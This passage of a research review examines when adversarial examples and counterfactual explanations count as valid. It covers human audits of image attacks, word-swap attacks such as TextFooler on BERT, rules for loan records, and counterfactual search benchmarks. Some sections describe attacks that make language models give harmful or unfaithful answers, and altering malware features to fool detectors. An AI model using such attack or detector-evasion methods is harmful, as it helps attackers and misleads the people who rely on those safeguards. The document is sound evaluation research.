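Another approach keeps a single budget but replaces pixel distance with a formula meant to predict how different two images look to people. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 measures of the difference between an altered image and its original by comparing them with people's ratings of how modified the images looked. The best measure, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings (1 would be a perfect match), and its correlation was close to zero for three of the six attacks.

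Measures that compare whole collections of images can do worse. One of them, a version of the standard realism score for generated images, gave its best result to an attack that recolours photographs so heavily that people found it the most obvious of all the attacks.

These ratings are the wrong target for a test of validity because an obvious change to an image can leave its class intact. Even a measure that predicted the ratings perfectly would not show whether the class had changed.

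### Attacks without a budget, checked by people

A tester can also replace the distance limit with human checks of the altered images. This allows recolouring, new textures and partial coverings, which a norm ball mostly excludes. Fazlija and colleagues tried six such attacks on an adversarially trained network. Each of their 346 participants rated 50 altered and 50 unaltered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They treated an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings for altered and unaltered photographs differed by no more than 0.2.

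None of the six attacks scored close to unaltered photographs. The least noticeable attack averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the unaltered photographs shown with it, and fooled the network in only 8% of attempts. The heavy recolouring attack fooled it in 92% of attempts but averaged −1.69.

The paper's definition also requires that people still see an altered image as belonging to its original class, but the participants did not judge this. This matters because one of the attacks produced images that the paper describes as entirely new and only vaguely similar to the originals. The study therefore shows that people notice these attacks, but not how many of the altered images are valid adversarial examples in the sense used here.

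Other studies have tested what people see in the altered images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with semi-transparent geometric patterns and set no limit on how much the images could change. Six people, with no time limit, labelled more than 93% of the pictures correctly at every level of opacity, while several networks did much worse. This is good evidence that the patterns usually preserve the class. But each person saw only 25 pictures per level, from ten classes chosen to be easy to tell apart. The main experiments used 1,000 classes, some so similar that a pattern might hide the difference. High average accuracy also does not show that any particular image is valid.

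In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five people compare each altered image with the original and vote on whether both show the "same item". This checks individual images, but it is a stricter test than whether the class is unchanged, because two different dogs are both labeled "dog" without being the same item.

People's time is the main cost of these methods. Fazlija and colleagues estimated that a full study of one attack costs about £215. They also tried replacing the human participants with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for about $5. It correctly labelled most images from four attacks as altered, but only 29% from the attack that people also found hardest to spot. Newer models may do better, but a tester would need to check their answers against people's before relying on them.

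### Removing or relabelling invalid images

Removing invalid images, as Bartoldson and colleagues do, is the easiest change to make to an existing benchmark. It keeps the same budget and attack, and needs people only at the end. Their list of 727 images should not become a permanent exclusion list, because it came from attacks on one network. Attacks on another network would alter the same photographs differently and leave some of them readable.

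A fairer version would have people label a random sample of the attacked images for each network, including those it got right. The tester would then compare the network's answers with people's labels, and set aside only the images that show no clear class. With 1,000 images, sampling error would be about three percentage points either way, small enough to tell whether a correction of almost six points is real. If an attack produced an invalid image, the tester should also search again for a valid one within the same budget before deciding that the network made no error.

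## Validity rules for text, tabular data and software

A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but a word can only be kept or replaced, so every change to a text is visible. Limiting the number of changed words does little to protect the true label, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In tables of personal data and in computer programs, many small changes to the features also describe a person or program that could not exist. Researchers in these fields therefore use rules that every altered input has to meet, instead of a norm ball.

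### How word-swapping attacks limit their changes

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. Its targets included BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. The paper reports that the altered texts keep their meaning, grammar and the label that people give them.

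TextFooler relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words or sentences so that similar ones point in similar directions. Two embeddings that point the same way have a similarity of 1. According to Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, TextFooler picks each replacement from the 50 words nearest to the original and requires a similarity of at least 0.5 between the two words and at least 0.878 between the original and altered sentences. Other attacks take replacements from a dictionary of synonyms or use a language model to fill the gap. A language model's replacements fit the context but can reverse the meaning, since "bad" fits almost everywhere that "good" does.

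*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives examples that passed TextFooler's filters. One review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT correctly labelled it negative. The attack changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT then labelled it positive with 99.8% confidence. The swap reverses the meaning of the clause, since a film that is just memorable is still memorable, if only barely. It is less clear that the swap reverses the whole review, which also calls the film "a ho-hum affair". In a favourable review, the attack changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT's change to negative looks reasonable.

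Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's sentence filter was also weaker than its threshold suggests, because it compared each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so a text could drift further with every swap. When they compared each version with the original, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. The faulty pixel limit in the dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere" allowed the same kind of drift.

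Morris and colleagues distinguish four rules that a text attack may have to follow: keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, change few characters, and look unmodified. Only the first bears directly on the true label, but keeping the meaning is not the same as keeping the label. If a classifier distinguishes modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. Calling a film "dull" instead of "clumsy" changes the meaning, but the review is still negative. Much of the disagreement between human audits comes from this difference between preserving the meaning and preserving the label.

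### Audits by human readers

Morris and colleagues took 100 altered texts for each attack and dataset and had ten people compare each one with its original, rating from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of an evolutionary attack averaged 2.70, both below the researchers' minimum of 4 ("agree"). The researchers warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning differs.

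Hauser and colleagues gave the highest estimate of invalid attacks. They estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks by four methods did not preserve the meaning. Five people rated each of 100 word swaps per method on a scale from 1 to 7, seeing a few surrounding words rather than the whole text. For TextFooler, 24% of the swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). The researchers then counted a text as valid only if all its swaps were valid, and assumed that the swaps were independent. Under these rules, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two about 6% and a text with three about 1%. Averaged over the number of swaps that TextFooler makes, the chance is about 4%.

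We can infer little about the true label from that estimate. In another of the film reviews, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens". The phrase no longer makes sense, but nobody would think the reviewer's opinion of the film had changed.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 participants whether short reviews were positive or negative. Some reviews were unaltered, and others had been altered by one of nine attacks. Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones, though the rate for altered reviews varied widely by attack.

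| How the attack finds its swaps | Reviews given the original label |
|---|---|
| A language model fills the gaps | BAE 55.4%, CLARE 55.4%, BERTAttack 71.1% |
| Evolutionary search | PSO 63.5%, FGA 84.2%, IGA 87.5% |
| One word at a time | PWWS 74.8%, TextFooler 85.9%, Kuleshov 86.8% |

In the paper, people put 28% of the altered reviews in a class other than the original label, compared with 11% of the unaltered ones. These figures alone don't show how many labels the attacks really changed. If readers were otherwise as accurate as before, the fall in accuracy from 89% to 71.9% could mean that about 22% of the alterations reversed the opinion, or that about 44% made it so unclear that readers had to guess.

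TextFooler's 85.9% is not significantly below the rate for unaltered reviews. This supports the claim by Jin and colleagues that people still give the texts the same class, although Hauser and colleagues estimate that only 4% keep their meaning. The two audits used different texts, but the main difference is the question people answered. TextFooler's reviews still read oddly. Participants thought a computer had altered 61.5% of them, compared with 21.4% of the unaltered reviews.

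Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the share of words changed, which ranged up to 40%, and how often readers gave the original label. A limit on changed words therefore can't preserve a text's label the way a pixel budget preserves an image's, although a stricter limit does make the text look less suspicious.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the *Adversarial GLUE* benchmark by applying 14 attack methods to five language tasks. Their breakdown of the results does not support the claim in their summary that around 90% of the examples from most attack methods changed the meaning or misled human annotators. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples for failing to fool other models or changing too many words. Five people then labelled each remaining example. Of these, the researchers dropped 30% to 40% because fewer than four people agreed on a label, and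 another 20% to 30% because the agreed label differed from the original. Clear label changes therefore made up roughly 4% to 12% of everything the attacks produced.

Even the 20% to 30% may be higher than usual. Any accurate model changes its answer when the true label changes, so a filter that keeps only examples that fool several models will favour invalid ones. Some of the examples that passed may also be invalid. In one, the attack changed a question about who has "influenced" your life to ask who has "infected" it, and the benchmark still labels the altered question a duplicate of one about influence.

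### Stricter filters

Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's thresholds to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. The average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4, while the attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word filter lowered the success rate most. On short film reviews, the attack succeeded 10.6% of the time with all three filters, 52.9% without the word filter, 28.7% without the sentence filter and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

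Hauser and colleagues point out that such strict thresholds also exclude swaps that people accept, so this fall does not prove that nearly all the earlier successes were invalid. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) argues that the main fault is in how attacks generate replacements, which better filters cannot fully repair. It also finds that the grammar checker misses wrong verb forms, which the stricter version of TextFooler often uses.

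### Language models as attackers and judges

Human audits are slow, so newer studies often use a language model to judge whether an attack has preserved the meaning. *LBA* (2026), which introduces another word-swapping attack, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly, but across five attacks it scored the altered reviews at only 61% to 66% for preserving meaning.

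*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) also used language models to rephrase whole questions, this time for models that had to answer from a supplied document. An attack succeeded if the rephrased question meant the same as the original but the answer was no longer faithful to the document. Two questions counted as equivalent if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, judged that each implied the other. When the documents contradicted common knowledge, one method led GPT-5-mini, an older OpenAI model, to answer unfaithfully on 70% of the questions it had first answered faithfully.

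Two people checked the judge on 150 examples. Sharma and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.80 and 0.86 on whether answers were faithful, but 0.68 and 0.64 on whether the questions meant the same, so the judge was less reliable on the criterion that decides validity. One of the other methods also encouraged the rephrasing model to introduce ambiguity. An ambiguous question can have more than one right answer, so if the judge misses the ambiguity, a reasonable answer counts as an error.

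In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a worked solution and help to train other models. They altered solutions to mathematics problems in three ways that should not affect correctness, and looked for changes in the score. Three annotators, who did not know which alteration they were looking at, then checked 500 of the altered solutions.

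| Alteration | Final answer unchanged | Reasoning still sound | Counted as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps added | 99.2% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Steps reordered | 94.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Confident phrases added | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

The invalid rate includes every solution with broken reasoning, although the true label in this study depends only on the final answer. The stricter count is better here because a model that scores steps should mark down a solution that uses a result before deriving it. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions they found, but annotators checked only a sample, so about one in nine of the unchecked reordered solutions is probably invalid too. These invalid solutions can't explain why one model, Math-Shepherd, gave a third of the reordered solutions a score at least 10% higher, since broken reasoning should lower a score.

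### Edits that are meant to change the label

All these attacks try to keep the true label, so they cannot expose a model that ignores a word it should respond to. To test for this, people edit a text just enough to change its true label. A contrast set combines test examples with such edits, usually made by experts on the dataset. Counterfactually augmented data adds similarly edited texts to the training examples, so that the model learns from both versions.

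Someone could edit a review that calls a film ho-hum and hardly memorable so that it calls the film delightful and highly memorable. A model that still labels the review negative has made an invariance error, like the models that still read a 3 after it was redrawn as a different digit. Testers can count how often a model labels both the original and the edited review correctly. If it is right on 90% of the originals and 70% of the edited texts, it is right on both in only 60% to 70% of the pairs, though its ordinary test score would be 90%.

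Training on pairs of original and edited texts can break misleading links between words and labels. Suppose most reviews of horror films in a dataset are negative, so a model learns to treat the word "horror" as criticism. If editors reverse the opinion in each review but leave "horror" in place, the word no longer predicts the label across the pairs. Randomising ink in the simplified digit example had the same purpose.

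People write these edits without searching for a particular model's weaknesses, so a good score does not show that the model would withstand an attack. Editors also have habits, such as adding "not", which a model can learn as a shortcut, so new editors should write some of the tests. Someone other than the editor should confirm each new label.

Counterfactually augmented data can be confused with counterfactual explanations because of its name, but its edits must change the true label, whatever the model does. A counterfactual explanation must change the model's output, even when a language model writes the explanation about itself.

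### Records that could exist

A loan record mixes pounds, years and yes-or-no answers, so a tester has to put the features on a common scale before distances between records are meaningful. The tester also needs rules about which records are possible. Some features are fixed because the attacker cannot change them, such as a past default recorded by a credit agency. Others have an allowed range or form. For example, the number of bank accounts must be a whole number. Relations between features are the easiest to overlook, as in this invented record.

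| | Loan | Term | Monthly payment | Total to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £9,000 | 36 months | £275 | £9,900 |
| Altered | £9,000 | 36 months | £260 | £9,900 |
| Repaired | £9,000 | 36 months | £260 | £9,360 |

Every value in the altered record is plausible, but the total is wrong, because 36 payments of £260 add up to £9,360. Correcting the total gives a possible record. The tester then has to run the model again, because the correction may change the label back.

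Validity rules can greatly affect robust accuracy. Suppose a model labels 85 of 100 records correctly, and an attack that ignores the rules fools it on 60 of those 85, for a robust accuracy of 25%. If 50 of the 60 altered records are impossible, the 25% includes errors on records that nobody could submit. Discarding them raises the figure to 75%, but that figure comes from too weak a search, because the attack never looked for possible alternatives to the discarded records. An attack that searches only among possible records might fool the model on 35, for a robust accuracy of 50%. As with images, even this is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

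A record that satisfies the validity rules can still have an uncertain true label. For example, raising a loan applicant's income from £30,000 to £45,000 may break no rule. She may be more likely to repay if she found a better job, but not if she lied on the form. Both cases produce the same record, so a distance between records can't be used to distinguish changes that preserve the label from those that alter it. Careful judges can at least inspect an altered photograph, but for a loan the tester has to specify how the change came about. The limits on an attacker also differ from the limits on what a person can change to get a better decision, because a liar can claim a higher income at once while an honest applicant has to earn it.

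### Programs and their feature vectors

A malware detector usually converts each file into a feature vector, a list of numbers that records, for example, which permissions an app requests and which system functions it calls. Whether the app is malicious depends on what it does when it runs, so Gilmer and colleagues treat malware as a case where the attacker must preserve the malware's function and human perception may play no part.

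Any grid of valid pixel values is a picture, but many feature vectors do not correspond to any working program. Suppose one feature records that an app calls the function for sending messages, and another that it requests permission to do so. An attack might change the second feature from 1 to 0 so that the detector classifies the app as harmless, but an app with those features could not send its messages. Features can also depend on one another because code that adds one often adds others. The working program closest to the altered vector may therefore have a different vector, which the detector still recognises as malicious.

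To validate an adversarial example, the tester must confirm that the altered program runs, compare its behaviour with the original's, and run the detector on features newly extracted from the altered program. Running both versions on the same inputs can reveal a difference but cannot prove that they always behave alike, and no general method can decide this for every pair of programs. A tester can restrict the attack to changes proven to preserve the program's behaviour, but this leaves other harmless changes untested.

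Tests on feature vectors are still useful for proving robustness. If no vector within the budget changes the detector's label, no real program with a vector in that budget can change it either. But a vector that fools the detector does not show that a real program can fool it until someone builds a program with that vector. The same is true of loan records.

### Output without a single right answer

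The error-region condition does not apply to a model that writes free text, because many answers to a request can be acceptable and there is no single true label. Researchers who test whether a model can be made to give harmful answers rely on a judge, so the success rate depends on the judge and on the definition of harm. They must decide, for example, whether to count an answer that complies with a harmful request but gets the facts wrong. Sharma and colleagues had an easier task because they could compare each answer with a document.

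In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 answers on a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. The raters judged whether the model had complied, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. Fewer answers would probably count if the raters had judged whether each one would help someone cause harm. On a balanced selection of these answers, four automatic judges agreed with the human ratings only slightly more often than chance.

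The people rated only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result doesn't cover the plain refusals that most attempts produce. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which is inconsistent. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper also says that higher ratings were rarer. In that case, people considered only 22% of the flagged answers harmful.

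*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reported a more favourable result. On 100 prompts, automatic judges agreed with four human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. That was 83% of the time, so two raters still disagreed on about one answer in six. This result is compatible with the less favourable one, because agreement is easier when a sample includes clear refusals.

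Repeated attempts make a judge's mistakes matter more. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100. If a model gives 100 harmless answers to the same request, the judge has a 63% chance of flagging at least one, and a test that stops at the first flag would then record a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that made the most attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards. Their correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful, so it cannot account for harmful answers the judge missed. They recommend collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first.

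## When a counterfactual explanation is valid and how one is found

In the first section's example, a lender looks only at income and requires £45,000 for a loan, but one search stopped at £43,500. The statement "had you earned £43,500, you would have received the loan" is therefore false. Freiesleben describes a counterfactual explanation as a true conditional of this form, in which changing the input changes the model's decision. An altered input that leaves the decision the same does not explain what would have reversed it, however close it comes to the threshold.

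The lender could truthfully say that even £43,500 would not have been enough. That may be worth knowing, but the applicant still does not know what would have been enough. A failed search also does not show that no valid counterfactual exists, just as a failed attack does not show that a model is robust.

Whether an output counts as changed depends on what the searcher asked for. If a loan model's possible outputs are "refuse", "refer to a loan officer" and "grant", a move from "refuse" to "refer" is enough unless the searcher asked for "grant". A searcher can also require a minimum score, such as a 60% predicted chance of repayment. But if the lender grants loans only at 70% or above, a record that scores 65% passes the searcher's test and still doesn't get the loan, so the test has to use the lender's threshold.

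Some models predict a number instead of a class. In *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked for a rise in the prediction equal to 20% of the target's range and measured the average miss. Two methods missed by about 0.1 on targets scaled from 0 to 1, half the requested rise. An average miss does not show how many predictions came close enough, so a tester who wants a validity rate must first decide how large a miss to accept.

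### Why a search can stop short

The income search fell short of the threshold whatever the weight λ, and the same happens with several features. Let the model's score be f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights of the features, and let the lender grant the loan only if the score is above 0. With squared distance and squared error, the shared objective becomes

minimise over δ:  ‖δ‖² + λ · (f(x + δ) − s)²

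Here δ is the change to the input and s is the target score. Write m for the missing score, s − f(x). At the minimum, the derivative is zero, so δ + λ(w·δ − m)w = 0. The change must therefore point in the direction of w, and solving for its length gives

δ = λmw / (1 + λ‖w‖²)

new score = s − m / (1 + λ‖w‖²)

Pawelczyk and colleagues derive the same solution with λ multiplying the distance instead. In the second formula, the new score falls short of the target by m / (1 + λ‖w‖²). A larger λ reduces this shortfall but never removes it.

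Take w = (3, 4), so that ‖w‖² = 25, and an applicant with a score of −5.

| Target score | λ | Change δ | New score | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | (0.43, 0.57) | −1.43 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | (0.58, 0.77) | −0.19 | refused |
| 0 | 10 | (0.60, 0.80) | −0.02 | refused |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.47, 0.63) | −1.07 | refused |
| 0.5 | 1 | (0.63, 0.85) | 0.29 | granted |

With a target of 0, the change approaches (0.6, 0.8) as λ grows. This limit is on the boundary, where the score is exactly 0 and the lender still refuses. DeepFool, an attack that moves the input directly toward the nearest boundary, would reach the same point in one step.

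Aiming past the boundary solves the problem if λ is large enough. With a target of 0.5, the score becomes positive once λ exceeds 0.4. As in the Carlini–Wagner attack, choosing the smallest λ that works keeps the change small. At λ = 1, the change has a length of 1.06, slightly more than the distance of 1 to the boundary.

A neural network's score does not rise at a constant rate, so the formula holds only over short distances. The final record may also need correcting. If a model has a separate column for each occupation, a gradient search might return someone who is 60% nurse and 40% clerk. Rounding this to "nurse" makes the record possible, but the searcher then has to check the label again, as with the repaired loan record in the previous section.

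### Counting successes and failures

The usual measure is the validity rate:

validity rate = distinct generated inputs that give the requested output / all distinct generated inputs

Leaving out failures inflates this rate. Suppose a method tries to explain 100 loan refusals and returns 60 records, of which 54 would get the loan. Its rate is 90% if we divide by the records it returned, but 54% if we divide by all the applicants. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), which compares 27 methods, divides by every case the method tried to explain. *FlowCF* (2026), which presents a method for tables that mix numbers and categories, does the same.

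Duplicates distort the validity rate when a method offers each person several suggestions. If four of its five suggestions are the same valid record and the fifth is invalid, its validity rate is 80%, but only one of its two distinct suggestions is valid. Ahmed and colleagues report both the share of suggestions that are valid and the share of valid suggestions that are distinct. In their results, the four methods that offer multiple suggestions produced no duplicates among the valid ones, but distinct suggestions can still be nearly identical. On a German credit dataset with a neural network, DiCE's valid suggestions were on average 1.07 apart, while those of a method called Diverse Dist. were 0.26 apart. Someone who can't follow one of the second method's suggestions may not be able to follow the others either.

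Failures also affect the average distance between the suggestions and the original. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), DiCE had a validity rate of 33% but a closeness score of 0.917, where higher means closer. The paper's own method was always valid and scored 0.900. The paper explains that failed outputs score well on closeness because they stay near the original. It corrects for this by multiplying closeness by validity, which lowers DiCE's score to 0.305. This penalises failure, but the combined score does not show how close the valid suggestions are.

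Leaving out the failures creates a different problem, because it can make a method that fails on harder cases look better. Suppose one method succeeds only for the 60 easiest of 100 applicants, at a distance of 1 each. Another finds the same 60 suggestions and also succeeds for the other 40, at a distance of 4 each. The second method is at least as good for everyone, yet its average distance is 2.2 and the first method's is 1. On the 60 applicants for whom both succeed, both methods have an average distance of 1.

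*FlowCF* averages distance over valid suggestions only, and Ahmed and colleagues appear to do the same, although their formula divides by the total number of people. For one method, they report a validity rate of 58% among 50 people and an average of 1.034 changed features. Thirty changes across the 29 valid suggestions would give that average, but no whole number of changes across all 50 people would. Leaving out invalid suggestions makes distances hard to compare between methods with different validity rates.

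### How the search methods compare

The method of Wachter and colleagues follows the gradient of the shared objective, as in the linear example. It needs a model with usable gradients, and it pushes the result toward validity without requiring it.

DiCE also uses gradients, but searches for several altered inputs at once. Its objective rewards inputs for getting the requested label, staying near the original, and differing from each other. The same person might then see one suggestion to earn more and another to borrow less.

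C-CHVAE uses a generative model, which learns to produce records like those in its training data. One network compresses a record into a short code, and another turns codes back into records. The method tries codes near the applicant's own, widening the search until the classifier gives a decoded record a different label. Because the second network learned from real records, the suggested record is more likely to resemble a real one.

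FACE links similar records in the data and searches for a path from the applicant, through well-populated regions, to a record that the model accepts. The path shows intermediate steps as well as the destination. The search can fail if the data are too sparse to connect the applicant to an accepted record.

Exact solvers treat the requested output as a requirement. In many networks, each internal unit either passes on its input or returns zero. A solver can represent that choice as a yes-or-no variable and the rest of the network as linear equations, then look for the smallest change to the input that meets every constraint. If it finishes, it either returns a valid counterfactual or proves that none exists under the stated rules, so there is no λ to tune. The search can be very large, however. The network Ahmed and colleagues tested has 96 such units, which allow up to 2⁹⁶ combinations,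 although a good solver can rule out most of them without checking each one.

The table gives their results for that network on a credit-default dataset, with 50 people the model had refused. Proplace represents the solver-based methods. It is also designed to keep its suggestions valid if the model changes slightly, so its distances may not be the smallest possible.

| Method | Validity | Distance | Features changed, of 20 | Time for all 50 |
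|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 70% | 0.17 | 7.9 | 38 s |
| DiCE | 100% | 1.08 | 7.8 | 349 s |
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 2.11 | 11.9 | 0.8 s |
| FACE | 90% | 0.47 | 6.4 | 1.2 s |
| Proplace | 100% | 0.65 | 6.2 | 91 s |

Wachter's method has the shortest average distance here, but that average probably covers only the 35 people for whom it succeeded. C-CHVAE always succeeded and was the fastest, but its suggestions were almost 13 times as far away. The times cover only generating suggestions, not training C-CHVAE's generative model.

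The results depended heavily on the type of model. With a linear model on the same data, Wachter's method found valid counterfactuals for all 50 people and took 0.8 seconds. Ahmed and colleagues write that the method consistently runs in under a second, but their own figures support this only for linear models. Another method, LARR, replaces the model with a linear approximation near the applicant and searches that. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, its validity rate was 100% for a linear model and 0% for the network. Its suggestions for the network may have crossed the approximation's decision boundary but not the network's.

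The ranking of these methods could change with a different sample, settings or dataset. With 50 people, a validity rate of 70% has a sampling error of about 13 percentage points either way. Most methods ran with their published default settings, and better settings might have made some of the failed gradient searches succeed, as a larger λ or a higher target did in the linear example. DiCE's validity rate was 100% here but 33% in the breast cancer study. C-CHVAE gave the most distant suggestions in this test, but Furman and colleagues ranked it third closest of seven methods on classification tasks.

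Furman and colleagues also found that most methods for explaining individual decisions reached perfect validity, so telling them apart often requires another measure, such as running time. C-CHVAE took 11.7 seconds on average, while the slowest method, CEGP, took 474.

Some methods look for one piece of advice that works for everyone. This is difficult because, as in the linear example, the shortest path to the boundary can have the same direction for all applicants but be twice as long for someone with a score of −10 as for someone with −5. AReS looks for a single fixed change, and in the benchmark by Furman and colleagues that change was valid for only 17% of people in a dataset about income. GLOBE-CE fixes the direction but lets the size of the change vary, and its validity was perfect or nearly perfect.

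### Fewer changes, and changes a person can make

A suggestion with many small changes can be harder to follow than one with a single larger change. In the linear example, the shortest route to the boundary changes the two features by 0.6 and 0.8, a straight-line distance of 1. Changing only the second feature requires a change of 1.25, which is a longer distance but a smaller total than 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Replacing the squared straight-line distance in the objective with the sum of the sizes of the changes therefore tends to give a sparser suggestion, meaning one that changes fewer features.

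A method can suggest changes to only a few features without losing much validity. On the credit data and network in the table, a method called CoGS changed 1.3 features on average, and its suggestions were valid for 98% of people, at a distance of 0.42. C-CHVAE changed many more features because its second network rebuilds the record from a code, a step that can alter any feature the user has not fixed.

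The number of changed features also depends on how one counts them. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses the number of features that differ, and *FlowCF* uses the share that differ, calculated separately for numerical and categorical features. If each occupation has its own column, a move from clerk to nurse changes two columns, although only the person's occupation has changed. Counting columns would make this move look less sparse than a pay rise, which changes one column.

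As with attacks on loan records, some features are fixed and others depend on one another. A person who takes three years to earn a degree, for example, will be three years older. Advice also has to account for features that can change in only one direction, such as age. In a gradient search, the simplest way to keep a feature fixed is to leave it out of the optimisation. C-CHVAE passes fixed features through unchanged, and a solver can take any of these limits as constraints. If the second feature in the linear example is fixed, the applicant has to raise the first by more than 1.67 to get the loan.

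A method can have a high validity rate and still break such limits. Ahmed and colleagues declared sex and age group unchangeable in the credit data. Two methods, RBR and ROAR, found valid counterfactuals for everyone on the neural network, but they changed an average of exactly 20 of the 20 features, so they must have changed sex and age group too. The changes may have been tiny, because the count includes any difference. Even so, a tester should check that the fixed features are unchanged before treating a suggestion as advice.

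Enough limits on the allowed changes can leave no valid counterfactual. If a lender refuses everyone with a recorded default, an applicant who has one could not have secured the loan by earning more or by changing anything else she controls. A method that leaves such people out of its results would hide this.

Whether to limit which features a counterfactual can change depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a model denied a woman a loan but would have granted it to an otherwise identical man. She cannot use this as advice, but it is strong evidence for a discrimination complaint. These limits are therefore requirements for recourse, the use of a counterfactual as advice, and not part of the definition of validity. Researchers disagree about whether a counterfactual must also resemble real data to explain anything.

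Neither distance nor the number of changes measures how hard a change is for a particular person. An extra £2,000 in salary may be easy for someone with a pending promotion and impossible for someone on a fixed pension, even though the change looks the same in the data. Ahmed and colleagues accept that these measures are only stand-ins for what people can do, and that judging whether an explanation is useful often requires studies with people.

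### Explanations that hold for more than one record

The validity condition used so far concerns one altered record. Amgoud and Cooper compare it with two conditions that cover more records in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). They treat an explanation as a set of feature values, such as "income £45,000", and assume that each feature has finitely many possible values.

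- Weak validity: if the stated values replace the corresponding ones in the original input, and everything else stays the same, the model gives a different label.
- Strong validity: every possible input with the stated values gets a different label from the original's, whatever its other values are.
- Sceptical validity: every input that differs from the original in exactly the stated values gets a different label, whatever the new values are.

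The first two suit explanations of the form "if this had been the case", and the third suits those of the form "if this had not been the case", where "this" is something true of the original input. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate them with a model that decides where to take a friend, based on the weather and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
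| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Suppose it is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the model chooses the cinema. "If she had liked skiing" is weakly valid, because the model would then choose the mountain. It isn't strongly valid, because on a mild day the model chooses the cinema even for a skier. "If it had been hot" is strongly valid, because the model chooses the beach on every hot day.

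If it is mild and the friend likes climbing, the model chooses the mountain. The explanation "if it had not been mild" is sceptically valid, because both hot and freezing weather lead to a different choice. On the freezing day with the friend who likes reading, no sceptically valid explanation exists, because changing the temperature, the activity or both might still lead to the cinema.

A strongly valid explanation is always weakly valid. All three conditions can hold together, but the sceptical condition may hold only because there is nothing to test. For example, "If it had been hot" meets it on the freezing day only because the original input does not contain "hot", and no input can differ from the original by losing a value that the original never had.

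Conflicts appear when an explanation method must also return something for every input and every model. Amgoud and Cooper prove that it then cannot always meet

- strong validity, if it may state only values that the original lacks;
- sceptical validity, if it may state only values that the original has;
- weak validity, if it may state only values that the original has.

The last conflict is immediate, since giving an input a value it already has changes nothing. A lender that grants loans only to people with a job and no past default illustrates the first conflict. One applicant has no job and no past default. For her, "If you had had a job" is weakly valid but not strongly valid, because the lender refuses people who have a job and a default. The only strongly valid explanation is "a job and no default", which repeats the fact that she has no default.

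Weak validity avoids this problem. If the model gives at least two different labels, some input has a different label from the original, and the values in which the two inputs differ form a weakly valid explanation. This helps explain why weak validity is the usual standard. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce weakly valid explanations. Their result guarantees that one exists when all features can change, but a particular search may still fail to find it.

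Checking weak validity takes only one run of the model, but checking strong validity can require testing every combination of the other features. Amgoud and Cooper prove that checking strong validity is co-NP-complete even when all features are yes-or-no and the model is a known logical formula, so no known method is fast in every case.

They suggest that people would prefer "if it had not been mild" to a list of alternatives because it is shorter. This is reasonable, but they did not test it with users. For a loan applicant, "if your income had not been £30,000" would be short but unhelpful, even if true, because it doesn't include an income to aim for.

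### What EU law asks for

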